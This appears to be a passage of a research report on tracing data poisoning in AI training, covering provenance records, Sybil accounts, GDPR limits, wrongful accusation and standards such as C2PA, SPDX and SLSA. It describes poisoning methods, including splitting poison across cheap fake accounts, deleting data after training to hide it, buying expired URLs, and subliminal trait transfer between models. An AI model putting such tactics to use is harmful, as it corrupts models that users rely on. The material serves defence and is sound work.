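Suppose 30 repositories hold the poisoned file, and the training set keeps only the copy from the most popular one, which belongs to an honest developer who copied the file. Deleting everything from the attacker's account then removes nothing from the training set, and an investigator who traces the fault to the kept copy will blame the wrong person. Deleting the kept copy and rerunning the pipeline doesn't help either, because one of the other 29 copies takes its place.

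Deleting the whole cluster of near-duplicates would remove all 30 poisoned copies but might also remove clean files. An attacker who adds one bad line to a well-known program creates a near-duplicate of a harmless original. Clusters also grow by chaining: if file A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together even if A and C have little in common. To separate the poisoned copies from the rest, an investigator needs the hash and source of every file in the cluster, including those the pipeline discarded.

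The third version of The Stack mostly meets this requirement. Its full corpus keeps the near-duplicates, with a cluster number for each and a list of all the repositories that contain an identical file. The smaller training set leaves out both fields, but an investigator can recover them by looking up a file's hash in the full corpus. When a file occurred in several repositories, the first version named only some of those repositories.

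Duplicates can also be evidence. If several of the 50 accounts in the chat-service example sent nearly identical coin-flip prompts, their similarity would be one of the best signs that one person ran them. A company that keeps one copy and doesn't record which accounts sent the others loses this evidence before anyone knows there is an attack to investigate.

The next step replaces the text with token numbers and joins files end to end to fill sequences of equal length. Lozhkov and colleagues began with sequences of about 4,000 tokens, so the poisoned file would share a sequence with other files or continue from one sequence into the next. The output is an array of integers with no place for a repository or username, so the link to the source, if still intact, is most likely to break at this step. To preserve it, the program must write an index that lists the files in each sequence and the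 position where each begins.

Finally, the developer mixes the code with other data in chosen proportions and shuffles the sequences. Lozhkov and colleagues allowed up to five passes over their dataset, so the poisoned file might enter training at five different steps. The developer can easily reconstruct the shuffled order because it comes from a pseudorandom generator. With the generator's starting number (the *seed*), the list of inputs and the program, the developer can compute which sequences the model saw at step 40,000. The developer must also log interruptions such as restarts and skipped batches, or the computed order will differ from the real one.

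### Signatures, logs and Merkle trees

Records are of little use if an intruder or a dishonest employee can change them undetected. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, Microsoft, 2021) describes an early design that addresses this problem in machine learning, adapted from a system for authenticating news photographs and videos. The adapted system, VAMP, gives each dataset, program and model a *manifest*, a small file with an identifier, hashes of the contents and pointers to the manifests of whatever the object came from. For example, a fine-tuned model's manifest points to the original model's. Before training, the developer recomputes the hashes and checks them against the manifests.

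The creator of each object signs its manifest. A *digital signature* is a number that the signer computes from the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows whose key signed the data and that nobody has changed the data since. It does not show whether the data is harmful.

VAMP, proposed by Stokes and colleagues, would catch someone who altered a dataset after its creator had signed it, but not a user who submitted poisoned data before then. They present it as a way to prevent data poisoning and contrast it with statistical detectors, which miss some poisoned data and flag some clean data. The comparison is somewhat misleading because the two methods address different attacks. VAMP also attaches manifests to whole datasets, so an investigator could not use them to trace a conversation to an account. The paper describes a design and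 includes no experiment with poisoned data.

The same tools are more useful for tracing when applied to single contributions. Chat users don't sign their messages, but the company can sign a record of each conversation as it arrives. The signature is evidence that the company received this text from this account and has not since changed the record to attribute it to another account.

A signature does not prove when the signer made it, because the signer's clock may be wrong or deliberately false. Stokes and colleagues therefore write each manifest, or its hash, to a ledger that preserves the order of entries. The company can add records to such an *append-only log* but cannot change or delete earlier ones without detection. The log can hold hashes instead of conversations, so the company can delete a conversation and leave the log intact.

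A *Merkle tree* makes such a log cheap to check. The program hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

h_parent = H( h_left ‖ h_right )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The program repeats this with the resulting hashes until only one, the *root*, remains. Changing any record changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root.

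To prove that a record belongs to the log, the company supplies the record and, for each level of the tree, the neighbouring hash. The checker combines these step by step and compares the result with the root. A tree for a million records has 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Without a tree, the checker would have to download all the records or trust the company.

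The proof depends on the checker having a root that the company can't change. If the company keeps the only copy, it can rewrite a record, recompute the whole tree and present the new root as the old one. It should therefore send each day's root to an outside party. Even then, the log can prove only that certain records existed on a certain day, not that the company recorded every contribution or that training used only what was in the log. To ensure that training used only logged contributions, the training program would have to check each batch against the log as it reads it. Stokes and colleagues considered such checks and noted that VAMP would need separate hashes for every batch size a developer might try. Hashing each contribution separately avoids this, because a batch of any size is then a list of known hashes.

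*The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) explains that Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, identifies each item by a hash computed from the item itself. A folder's identifier depends on the files inside it, and a commit's identifier depends on the whole folder, so someone who holds the commit's identifier can detect a change to any file. The second version of The Stack consists of such identifiers, and users fetch the files from the archive.

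For the third version, Hugging Face crawled GitHub directly and put the text into the dataset. Users no longer need the archive to read it, but tracing a file back to its original now depends on GitHub, where owners often delete their work. When BigCode collected the first version, it could still reach only 137.36 million (62%) of the 220.92 million repositories it had names for. The new version also identifies files with SHA-1, an older hash function. SHA-1 is adequate for spotting accidental duplicates, but researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, so a record meant to withstand an attacker should use SHA-256.

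### What the records cost to store

A record of about 300 bytes can hold two content hashes (64 bytes), a source identifier (32), codes for time, channel and consent (16), the duplicate cluster and a hash of the pipeline version (40), five training uses (80) and a signature (64). The 1,000,000 conversations in the chat-service example would need 300 megabytes, and ten billion web documents would need 3 terabytes. The Merkle tree adds about 64 bytes per record, and proving that a record is in a tree of ten billion takes 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kilobytes.

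Keeping records of discarded duplicates takes more storage. Records of 300 bytes each for all 51.76 billion files that BigCode downloaded would take up 15.5 terabytes. This is still small compared with the files themselves, which an investigator may also need because a hash cannot be searched for a suspicious phrase. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), BigCode's organisers kept the original 102 terabytes behind the first version, partly to determine where code came from.

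Recording the state of the model takes far more storage. Banerjee and Aarne discuss an audit trail that could include the weights, gradients and data batch for every training step, and expect it to create major storage bottlenecks. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would require 1.4 petabytes for the weights alone. It is more practical to save the model occasionally and keep a complete record of the data order. The company can then return to a model saved before the first poisoned batch, although it may also have to repeat some clean training.

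### Data that models produce

Many contributions influence a chat model without being in its training data. A company can use ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how users would rate a reply, and then train the chat model on the reward model's scores. In the chat-service example, the chat model might learn from five million of its own replies, so a search of its training data would find none of the attacker's 1,000 poisoned conversations. If the company deleted those conversations but kept the old reward model, the next chat model would learn from the same distorted scores.

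Suppose the chat model writes two million training examples for its successor. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example, which would let the company trace the poisoned ratings through the reward model, the chat model and the synthetic examples to the successor. But the resulting list would include all two million examples, because each one descends from all the data behind the chat model. Most of them may be unaffected by the attack, so the company would still need tests or data attribution to narrow the list.

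Reading synthetic examples and deleting the suspicious ones may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that looks unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the procedure. The researchers told a "teacher" model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes picked up the obsession and answered questions about its favourite animal with enthusiasm for cats. The transfer also occurred after the researchers had filtered the data. If a planted preference can transfer this way, a reviewer can't detect it by reading the text, and a record of which model generated the data may be the only warning.

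Researchers disagree about when this happens. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Banerjee and Aarne write that the effect occurs only if teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports them with tests on two model families, OLMo and Qwen. An OLMo student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats showed that preference in 1.7% of answers, compared with 1.5% before training. The results for dogs and tigers were no more convincing.

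*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the opposite in models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The trait passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Most of the detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million parameters, so the result may not apply to large chat models. It is still risky to ignore synthetic text just because a different family of model wrote it, and recording the generator takes only a few bytes.

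A model can also pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own outputs, each scored once by a "judge" model, and still picked up the judge's hidden trait. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between the scores of judges with and without the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed through the selection of training examples, though it also notes that subliminal learning appears to be brittle. The parents field in the table therefore covers models that scored or selected data as well as those that wrote it, and a filter that keeps the "best" million conversations belongs in the record too.

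### What an opt-out from The Stack removes

The Stack's records have been tested in practice, because BigCode lets developers withdraw their code. A developer looks up a GitHub username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack?" and submits a request. BigCode can verify the request automatically by checking that the account that sent it owns the repositories. It then leaves those repositories out of the next version. According to *The Stack* (2022), BigCode also keeps a record of each valid request, with pointers to the code, so that a later crawl does not add the code back.

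BigCode received few opt-out requests at first. *SantaCoder* (2023), which describes its first model, reports nine requests covering 299 repositories. Of these, 161 were already excluded because they lacked a suitable licence, and BigCode removed the other 138. By the time it prepared the data for its next model, StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. BigCode also removed some files that people had flagged as malicious, and described its list of such files as incomplete.

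The opt-out process works by repository and owner, and the owner isn't always the person who wrote the code. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a forum thread, a contributor to the NixOS software project objected to the use of their work but had no power to opt out for the organisation that owned the repositories. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that other people may also have copied the code into their own repositories, and that those copies are hard to remove. The cluster numbers in the third version would help to find the copies, but Hugging Face still describes opt-outs as removing repositories. An investigator removing poisoned code would face both problems, and an attacker might have made the copies on purpose.

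Removal has also been slow. BigCode's *Datasets* describes a plan to update The Stack every three months. But in the first edition, version 1.2 covers removal requests up to 9 February 2023, and version 1.3 covers those up to 29 July 2026, almost three and a half years later.

An opt-out does nothing to models that have already trained on the code. BigCode's terms require people who downloaded the dataset to switch to the newest version, but don't require them to retrain or withdraw a model. A developer called arborelia complained about one such case in *Legal issue(s)*, a post on Hugging Face's website. BigCode's tool reported that it had removed arborelia's code from version 2.1 of the dataset, but according to the post, the StarCoder2 models had trained on version 2.0.1, which was still available for download.

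BigCode can say which version of the dataset it used for each of its own models, and so whether a repository was in it. It knows much less about the models that others train. People had downloaded the first edition 50,200 times by May 2023, and *Fresh Data for Coding Models* names Nvidia and JetBrains among the companies that trained models on earlier versions. BigCode collects downloaders' contact details, but the dataset has no field for the models they train on it, so a developer who opts out cannot get a complete list of the models their code still affects.

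## Telling contributors apart within the limits of privacy law

The source field in a provenance record usually identifies an account rather than a person, so the one attacker in the chat-service example appears in the records as 50 users. To link those accounts, the company needs to know more about its users than their account names, but privacy law limits what it may collect and how long it may keep it.

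### How accounts mislead an investigator

When one person contributes through 50 Sybil accounts, the list of suspects may be too short, because nothing in one account's history links it to the other 49. Splitting the poisoned data among accounts also weakens methods that add up suspicion separately for each account, as calculated in a later section.

A hijacked account has the opposite effect. The record leads to the person whose password was stolen, and most of what that person contributed is genuine. The investigator needs the date of the takeover to separate the good conversations from the bad. The company can estimate that date only if it kept some sign of the takeover, such as a record of a login from an unfamiliar device.

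Shared devices and networks also make the list too long. If the company treats everyone behind a school's internet address as one contributor, it can lose the work of hundreds of students because of a single poisoned conversation. Anonymous posts have no account attached, so the investigator can only group them by wording, timing or website.

When users copy a prompt from someone else, an accurate record can still lead to the wrong person. An attacker might not need any accounts. They could post a coin-flip prompt on a forum as a game and let other people run it and rate the answers. Each rating would come from a real user with an ordinary history, so the investigator would have to search for the prompt's wording instead of looking for one owner behind the accounts.

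### What a false identity costs

Many services try to deter Sybil accounts by requiring something that costs money, such as a phone number. This works less well if one number can verify several accounts, as Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show. If a SIM card costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has further costs of c, then g accounts cost

K · ⌈g/m⌉ + g · c

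where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of cards. Maleki and colleagues used prices that another team had published for Google accounts in 2013–14. A SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents, a one-off verification code 14 cents, and an email address with a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups) about half a cent. They assumed five accounts per card, since groups of at least five accounts on one number contained 58% of the abusive accounts.

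At those prices, the attacker's 50 accounts would cost about $7.30 with a separate code for each, or $1.70 to $4.50 with ten shared SIM cards. Prices have surely changed since, but they would have to rise enormously to deter someone who wants to alter a widely used model.

Making verification more expensive can backfire. In Maleki and colleagues' model, raising the price of a code cost honest users more but not the attacker, who was buying SIM cards. Limiting each number to three accounts removed the attacker's saving if cards cost 42 cents, and limiting it to one did so at 14 cents, at no extra cost to honest people with one account. But the service must keep a link between each number and its accounts to enforce such a limit, and the limit may block families who share a phone.

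Other identifiers involve similar compromises. The prices for email and phone below come from the 2013–14 data, while the other entries are rough judgements.

| What the service keeps | Cost of faking it | Harm if it leaks | Honest users it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with an email address | About half a cent | Exposes contact details and past activity | Very few |
| Phone number | 3 to 15 cents | Scams and account takeovers | People without their own phone |
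| Payment card | Higher, though criminals sell stolen cards | Fraud, and usually a legal name | Children and people without a bank account |
| Device | Low if software can imitate it, otherwise the price of a device | Tracking across services | People who share a device |
| Network address | Low, because attackers can rent addresses | Approximate location | People on shared networks |
| Sign-up batch (accounts opened together) | Only patience, to spread the sign-ups out | Little on its own | Nobody, but a class that joins together looks suspicious |
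| Proof of personhood | High, because it takes another person's credential | Little if only a pseudonym leaks, severe if a biometric does | People without the required documents |

Proof of personhood aims to stop one person from posing as many without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one digital credential. The holder proves to a service that they have a valid credential by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The service receives a pseudonym that is always the same for that person on that service, so it can detect an attempt to open a second account. Other services receive different pseudonyms, and even the issuer cannot connect them.

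With one issuer, the attacker in the chat-service example would need credentials from 50 people. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, partly to limit the power of any one of them. A person could then hold one credential from each, so a service that accepted credentials from five issuers would limit the attacker to five accounts, plus any opened with credentials that other people sold or lent. The privacy protection also makes traceback harder, because the credentials won't help two companies discover that the same person poisoned ratings at both. They also don't help with comments crawled from websites that don't use them.

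Some systems scan a person's iris to check that the person is unique, as *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes. Under European law, iris scans used this way are among the most restricted kinds of data, and a company may process them only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent.

A service can also look for accounts that behave alike. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) applies this idea to a blockchain, using a measure called normalised compression distance. If C(x) is the size of record x after compression, and xy is the two records joined together, the distance is

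( C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)) ) / max(C(x), C(y))

When one sequence largely repeats another, the compressor needs little extra space for the second, and the distance between them is close to 0. The method found suspicious accounts with no financial link to a known group. It still worked when the researchers compared early behaviour with later behaviour, although it recovered fewer matches. The results may not apply to chat, because blockchain transactions are more regular than conversations and an attacker could ask a language model to reword every prompt. The company would also have to keep each account's history long enough to compare it.

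### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about anyone who can be identified, including through an online identifier. Article 5 requires organisations to collect only the personal data necessary for their stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). The article sets no fixed time limit, so a company that wants to keep links between contributors and their data for traceback has to state this purpose and justify how long it keeps them.

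Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation need not keep identifying information merely to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, that person's rights to access and erasure largely cease to apply, unless they supply details that identify them. A company that detaches ratings from accounts therefore has fewer legal duties, but it can no longer trace ratings to contributors. IAPP's *Article 11 GDPR processing data that does not require identification* adds that organisations may not use their GDPR duties as an excuse to collect more data. A company can still keep the links between ratings and accounts for security if it has a separate justification.

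Article 17 gives people a limited right to erasure. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, lists six grounds for a request, including withdrawn consent and data that the organisation no longer needs. There are also five exceptions, one of which covers data needed for legal claims. A company might use this exception to keep the records of 50 accounts that it suspects of an attack. The company would find it much harder to justify keeping the records of all 200,000 accounts in case one turns out to be hostile, and the EDPB criticises organisations that apply exceptions automatically.

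Privacy law may still apply after a company deletes the training data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. Among the safeguards it suggests is pseudonymisation that prevents anyone from combining data through individual identifiers. This would stop an investigator from looking up the other 19 conversations from an account. But the EDPB accepts that the safeguard may be inappropriate if the developer shows a reasonable need to gather different data about one individual, and a company could try to justify traceback on that basis.

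The same opinion gives companies a reason to keep provenance records. If a developer has used personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase that part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate. A developer that can't tell which part is affected is more exposed to this broader order.

### When deletion hides the cause of a fault

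Suppose a user asks the company to erase everything it holds about them. The company deletes the conversations and their provenance records, but keeps using the model it trained on them. If someone later reports a false answer that those conversations caused, the investigator can no longer find them, compare them with other accounts or work out which models were trained on them. An attacker could arrange this by submitting poisoned conversations, waiting until the company trains a model on them and then asking for erasure.

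Deletion can still help if the company retrains from scratch on its current data, because that leaves out the deleted poison. The fault may then disappear without anyone learning its cause. But the company would have little evidence that such an expensive repair was the right one, and most of the cheaper methods need examples of the poison, which it no longer has. Copies of the poison may also survive in other accounts or in synthetic text that the old model wrote.

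The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it. Users who change their minds during that time can have their data removed before it affects a model. For later requests, before deleting the record, the company should find out which models trained on the data, and test or repair those models if there is any sign of harm. Doing this separately for every request would be impractical, so the company would have to handle requests in batches.

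### Keeping less information about each person

A company can replace each account name with a *keyed pseudonym*:

pseudonym = HMAC(k, account name)

HMAC is a standard way of hashing data together with a secret key. Hashing an account's identifier this way always produces the same pseudonym, so an investigator can find all of the account's conversations without seeing the name. An ordinary hash would offer little protection, particularly for network addresses. IPv4, the older and still common type, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match. The company can also store keyed pseudonyms for payment cards and devices, so an investigator could see that 12 accounts used the same card without seeing its number.

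A separate team or an outside organisation should hold the key. Under the GDPR, data counts as pseudonymised only if the information linking it to a person is kept separately and protected. Such data usually remains personal data for a company that can obtain the key. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). An outside key holder might therefore change a company's duties, but the details are unsettled. Consultation on the EDPB's draft guidelines ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). Whoever holds the key, the pseudonym still groups everything one person wrote, and twenty conversations may be enough to identify that person.

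When a user requests deletion, the company could erase the text but keep its hash and the list of models that trained on it. If the same text turned up in another account, the company could match it and know which models to check. The hash would not match a reworded copy. Anyone who has the hash and guesses the exact text can also confirm that the company once held it. A keyed hash restricts this test to people with the key. Even so, the company could not assume that it had complied with the request, since the EDPB's report on erasure says that basic pseudonymisation does not count as deletion.

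*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) instead records the data's effect on training. It uses compressed gradients saved during training to trace poisoned data to the contributors who supplied it, so it still works after they have deleted their data. The gradients preserve more evidence than a hash does, but they may also reveal more about a contributor, since each one depends on what that person wrote.

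The company also has to decide when to delete the links. It could keep them until it retires the last model trained on the contribution. This fits the GDPR's wording better than an arbitrary number of years, because the company keeps the links to repair that model. But if every new model trains on the old log, the company may never delete them, so there should also be a fixed limit. Until the company deletes the links, a thief who steals both the records and the key learns as much as if it had taken no precautions.

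Finally, the company could allow staff to reconnect pseudonyms with accounts only after someone has reported a fault and a second team has reproduced it. Each search should cover only the suspect contributions and be logged. This prevents casual browsing, but the company still holds the data and has to justify keeping it. Reproducing the fault is also not enough to show who caused it, because, as Rose and colleagues note, someone could submit misleading examples to incriminate an honest contributor.

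Keyed pseudonyms preserve the most information for an investigator of any of these measures, because they keep the links between accounts. With a time limit and restricted access, they seem easier to defend than a permanent file of names, although a regulator could still find the retention period too long.

### Wrongful accusation

Even an accurate detector will accuse mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, tested a filter for datasets of images with text. On average it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, and it also removed data from collections that contained no poison. If a filter for conversations were equally accurate, the share of flagged conversations that were really poisoned in the chat-service example would be

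(0.984 × 1,000) / (0.984 × 1,000 + 0.054 × 999,000) ≈ 1.8%

The company would flag about 54,000 honest conversations along with 984 poisoned ones. If the errors were independent, an honest user with five conversations would have a 24% chance of being flagged at least once, and about 48,000 such accounts would be flagged. For most flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one clean conversation in a thousand.

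Requiring several flags per account would help, since nearly all of the attacker's conversations would be flagged. But false flags are unlikely to be independent. Someone who writes in an unusual dialect or enjoys strange prompts could trigger the filter repeatedly.

The amount of evidence a company needs should therefore depend on what it intends to do. Leaving a suspicious conversation out of the next training run does its author almost no harm, so a filter's output may be enough. The company can also stop training on an account's ratings while letting the owner keep using the service. This protects the model about as well as closing the account, and avoids accusing anyone.

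Before excluding a person, the company should reproduce the fault and show that it weakens when a model trains without that person's contributions. If the case depends on linking accounts, a shared network address is not enough evidence. Investigators should look for independent signs of a link, such as a shared payment card and nearly identical prompts, and check whether someone hijacked the account or the user copied the text. Even then, they may have shown only that a contribution caused harm, not that its author intended it.

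The company should tell the person which contributions are in question and let them respond to a reviewer who did not make the original decision. It may have to withhold some details of its detection methods, because those details would help a real attacker evade detection, but it can still show the person their own conversations. It should also keep the relevant records until the appeal ends and restrict access to the people handling the appeal.

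Stronger identities make these safeguards more important. Someone wrongly banned from an ordinary account can open another one, which is also why bans do little to stop attackers. Under the system Adler and colleagues propose, a service could recognise a banned person's pseudonym and refuse them permanently. A paid annotator who was wrongly banned could lose a source of income.

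## What provenance standards record and leave out

A company can keep its contributor records in any format if nobody else has to read them. When it sells a dataset or releases a model, other developers need to understand what they have received, and several organisations have published standards for describing it. Suppose the company in the chat-service example licenses its 1,000,000 rated conversations to a second developer, which trains several models on them and later discovers one poisoned conversation. That developer needs to find the other 19 conversations from the same account, preferably the remaining 980 poisoned ones too, and every model trained on any of them.

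Existing standards help much more with finding the models than the conversations. Several can link a model to its training datasets, but none requires a supplier to show which records came from the same contributor.

### The OASIS draft

OASIS, an international standards organisation, published a draft called Data Provenance Metadata 1.0 on 7 May 2026. The draft grew out of work by the Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies. The alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) proposed giving every dataset a unique identifier and recording eight kinds of information about it, including its source, legal rights, intended use and lineage (what has happened to it over time). According to Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024), experts from 19 companies worked on the standards, condensed the eight categories into three and tested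 them with more than 50 organisations. Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat then sponsored a committee to turn them into a formal standard (OASIS, 2025).

The original standards described whole datasets, not their tables, rows or elements, as the Alliance's senior policy director, Kristina Podnar, explained in CMS Critic's *Can you trust your AI data*. The committee's charter, which appears in OASIS's *Call for Participation*, also covers tags for databases, tables and columns. These tags don't help much with a malicious user. In a table of rated conversations, each row is one conversation and each column holds one kind of information, such as the prompt or the rating. A tag on the rating column describes all million ratings at once, so it doesn't distinguish the attacker's 1,000 rows from the rest. The charter lists "individual" granularity among the matters the committee should define,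 so a later version might cover single contributors.

Bobbitt's talk *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, which predates the draft, lists the baseline information: a title, a unique identifier, the issuer and source, dates, the format and method of generation, confidentiality levels, storage locations and licensing. The issuer and source fields are less useful for traceback than their names suggest. According to the CDP Institute, they document the legal entity responsible for creating the data, so in the example both would contain the name of the company that runs the chat service.

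Bobbitt's list includes neither a hash of the data nor a signature. A program could check that a description is complete, but the recipient would need another tool to detect later changes to the data. The charter also excludes tags for misinformation and leaves that judgement to the data's users, so a poisoned dataset can have a complete and accurate description.

Croissant, another metadata format for machine-learning datasets, offers a similar level of detail. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has added support for it to CKAN, a widely used program for running data portals. Portals that run on CKAN can now publish a dataset's lineage along with its column names and types.

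The OASIS charter aimed for a finished standard by late 2025, but the committee did not vote on a draft until spring 2026. The messages under Bobbitt's *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (2026) show that six of the eight voting members voted in favour, all of them employees of Cisco, IBM or Blue Street Data. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a public review until 12 June. In Hagen's *Receipt of dps-prov-meta-0-1-csdpr-01 feedback from Thomas Schmidt* (2026), one of the editors wrote that the committee would deal with the comments after that date. The clearest evidence of adoption is for the earlier version, which IBM tested and began to build into its internal data standards. According to the charter, Hugging Face's model cards, which are short documents that describe a model, have also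 incorporated it.

### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed Content Credentials, which are signed manifests, mainly to show where images and videos came from and how people had edited them. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to datasets and models and cites the VAMP design by Stokes, England and Kane as background.

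A dataset in a single file can have a single credential. If a dataset has many files, a top-level credential can either list each file as an *ingredient* or give the location and hash of every file in one list. Training data usually comes as text or binary files, which have no room for a credential, so the credential goes in a separate file. The organisation that issues the credential signs it, which lets a recipient verify who signed it and that the files have not changed.

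The company in the example could store every conversation as its own file. At roughly 100 bytes per entry, a list of a million files would take up 100 megabytes. The second developer could confirm that the poisoned conversation was on the list but could not use the list to find the other 19, because entries don't have to include information about the account. The company could fix this by sorting the files into one folder per pseudonym, but every recipient could then try to identify people from their grouped conversations.

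Photos and videos may arrive with their own credentials, and a shared signing key could help link several of them. But a contributor who wants to stay hidden can omit the credentials or use a different key for each account.

C2PA's method is much better at linking data to models. A model's credential can list the training dataset as an ingredient. For a fine-tuned model, the ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning data. Each *checkpoint* (a copy saved during training) can list the previous checkpoint and the data used since. C2PA also considers separate credentials for the small batches of data used in training, because an attacker could harm the model by reordering them. A company that kept all these records could identify the last checkpoint saved before a poisoned file entered training.

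A model's manifest links back to its ingredients, but an investigator who starts with a poisoned file needs to find the models trained on it. The file's credential can't list models built after it was signed, so the investigator has to search every model's manifest for that file or for a dataset that contains it. A company can easily do this for its own models if it writes a manifest for each one, but the file's original supplier can't search manifests that its customers never publish.

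Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification is dated 5 January 2026 (C2PA, 2026), and C2PA counts more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates. These numbers show broad support for labelling media, but they are little evidence of how many developers attach credentials to training data. OASIS, on a page comparing its own standard with others, describes C2PA as focused on image provenance. That description omits C2PA's guidance on machine learning, but it probably matches how most people use the standard.

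### Bills of materials

Software companies often publish a *bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program, so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats now cover AI as well.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Ecma International, a standards body, has adopted it as ECMA-424. Version 1.5, released in 2023, added support for describing models and datasets as components. Every component must have a type and a name, while hashes, licences, signatures and most other details are optional. A model's entry can include a model card that lists its training datasets, and a dataset's entry can name its owners and the people responsible for managing it. RAND's *Data Provenance* includes the machine-learning version of CycloneDX among the off-the-shelf tools it recommends.

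The Linux Foundation's SPDX added separate profiles for AI and datasets with version 3.0 in 2024. A dataset's entry must give its type, originator, download location, and build and release dates. SPDX also defines a "trained on" relationship between a model and a dataset. A developer who consistently recorded this relationship could look up every model trained on a given dataset. An earlier version of SPDX is an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962. C2PA points out that version 2.3 files carry no signature, so an attacker could change both a component and the hash that should expose the change. It recommends signing the SPDX file with a Content Credential.

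Both formats would let the second developer find its affected models if it had filled in the optional links, but neither would help it find the attacker's other conversations. The company could enter 200,000 originators for its dataset in SPDX, but the list would not show who wrote which conversation. SPDX would also let it describe every conversation as a separate component with its own originator, but that would turn a parts list into a database of people, available to anyone who received the list.

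This limitation comes from the purpose of a bill of materials. When a version of a software library has a flaw, every copy of that version has it, so the name and version are enough to find the affected programs. But when 0.1% of a dataset's records are poisoned, the name and version identify the dataset but not the poisoned records, and the developer may want to keep the other 99.9%.

### Signed records of how a model was built

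Other standards document the process that produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. A SLSA record describes the output of a *build*, the automated process that turns source code into a finished program. The record must include the output's hash, the type of build, the settings supplied from outside and the identity of the build system. Level 1 requires only that the record exist. From Level 2 the build system signs the record, and Level 3 adds protection against people misusing the build system to forge one.

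Under SLSA, a developer can treat a training run as a build and the model as its output, but the standard requires only a best effort to list all the inputs, so they could comply without naming every training dataset. GitHub and npm, a large registry of software packages, support SLSA records for ordinary software. Using these records for training runs is much less established.

The in-toto framework, which began at New York University, covers a sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry them out. Whoever performs a step signs a list of hashes of the input and output files. A verifier can then check that the files from one step entered the next unchanged. For the chat-service data, this would expose someone who swapped the dataset between duplicate removal and training, but not the attacker, whose conversations were in the log before the first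 step began. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts in-toto, gave the project its highest maturity rating in 2025.

OpenSSF's model-signing project released version 1.0 of its tool in the same year. The tool hashes all of a model's files, and the publisher signs the list of hashes. Nvidia uses it for models in its public catalogue. A valid signature shows that a customer has the model Nvidia published, but it contains no information about the training data. Signatures still help somewhat after a model is repaired, because customers can tell the repaired model from the faulty one.

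### What the security agencies advise

The NSA's *AI Data Security*, from May 2025, is joint guidance with two other US agencies and with cybersecurity centres in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends a signed, append-only database. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version, and any lasting change to an item should become a new entry. The developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the NSA and its partners advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

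Some of the advice concerns datasets that list web addresses, from which each developer downloads the content. An attacker can buy an expired address and replace its content. The agencies report that buying enough addresses to poison one such dataset could cost as little as 60 dollars. They therefore want the dataset's publisher to attach a hash to every item, and the developer to discard any download that does not match its hash.

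The agencies accept that hashes are little help for text crawled directly from the web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. They suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. An attacker could get round this with the kind of automated commenting campaign that Graf and colleagues consider feasible.

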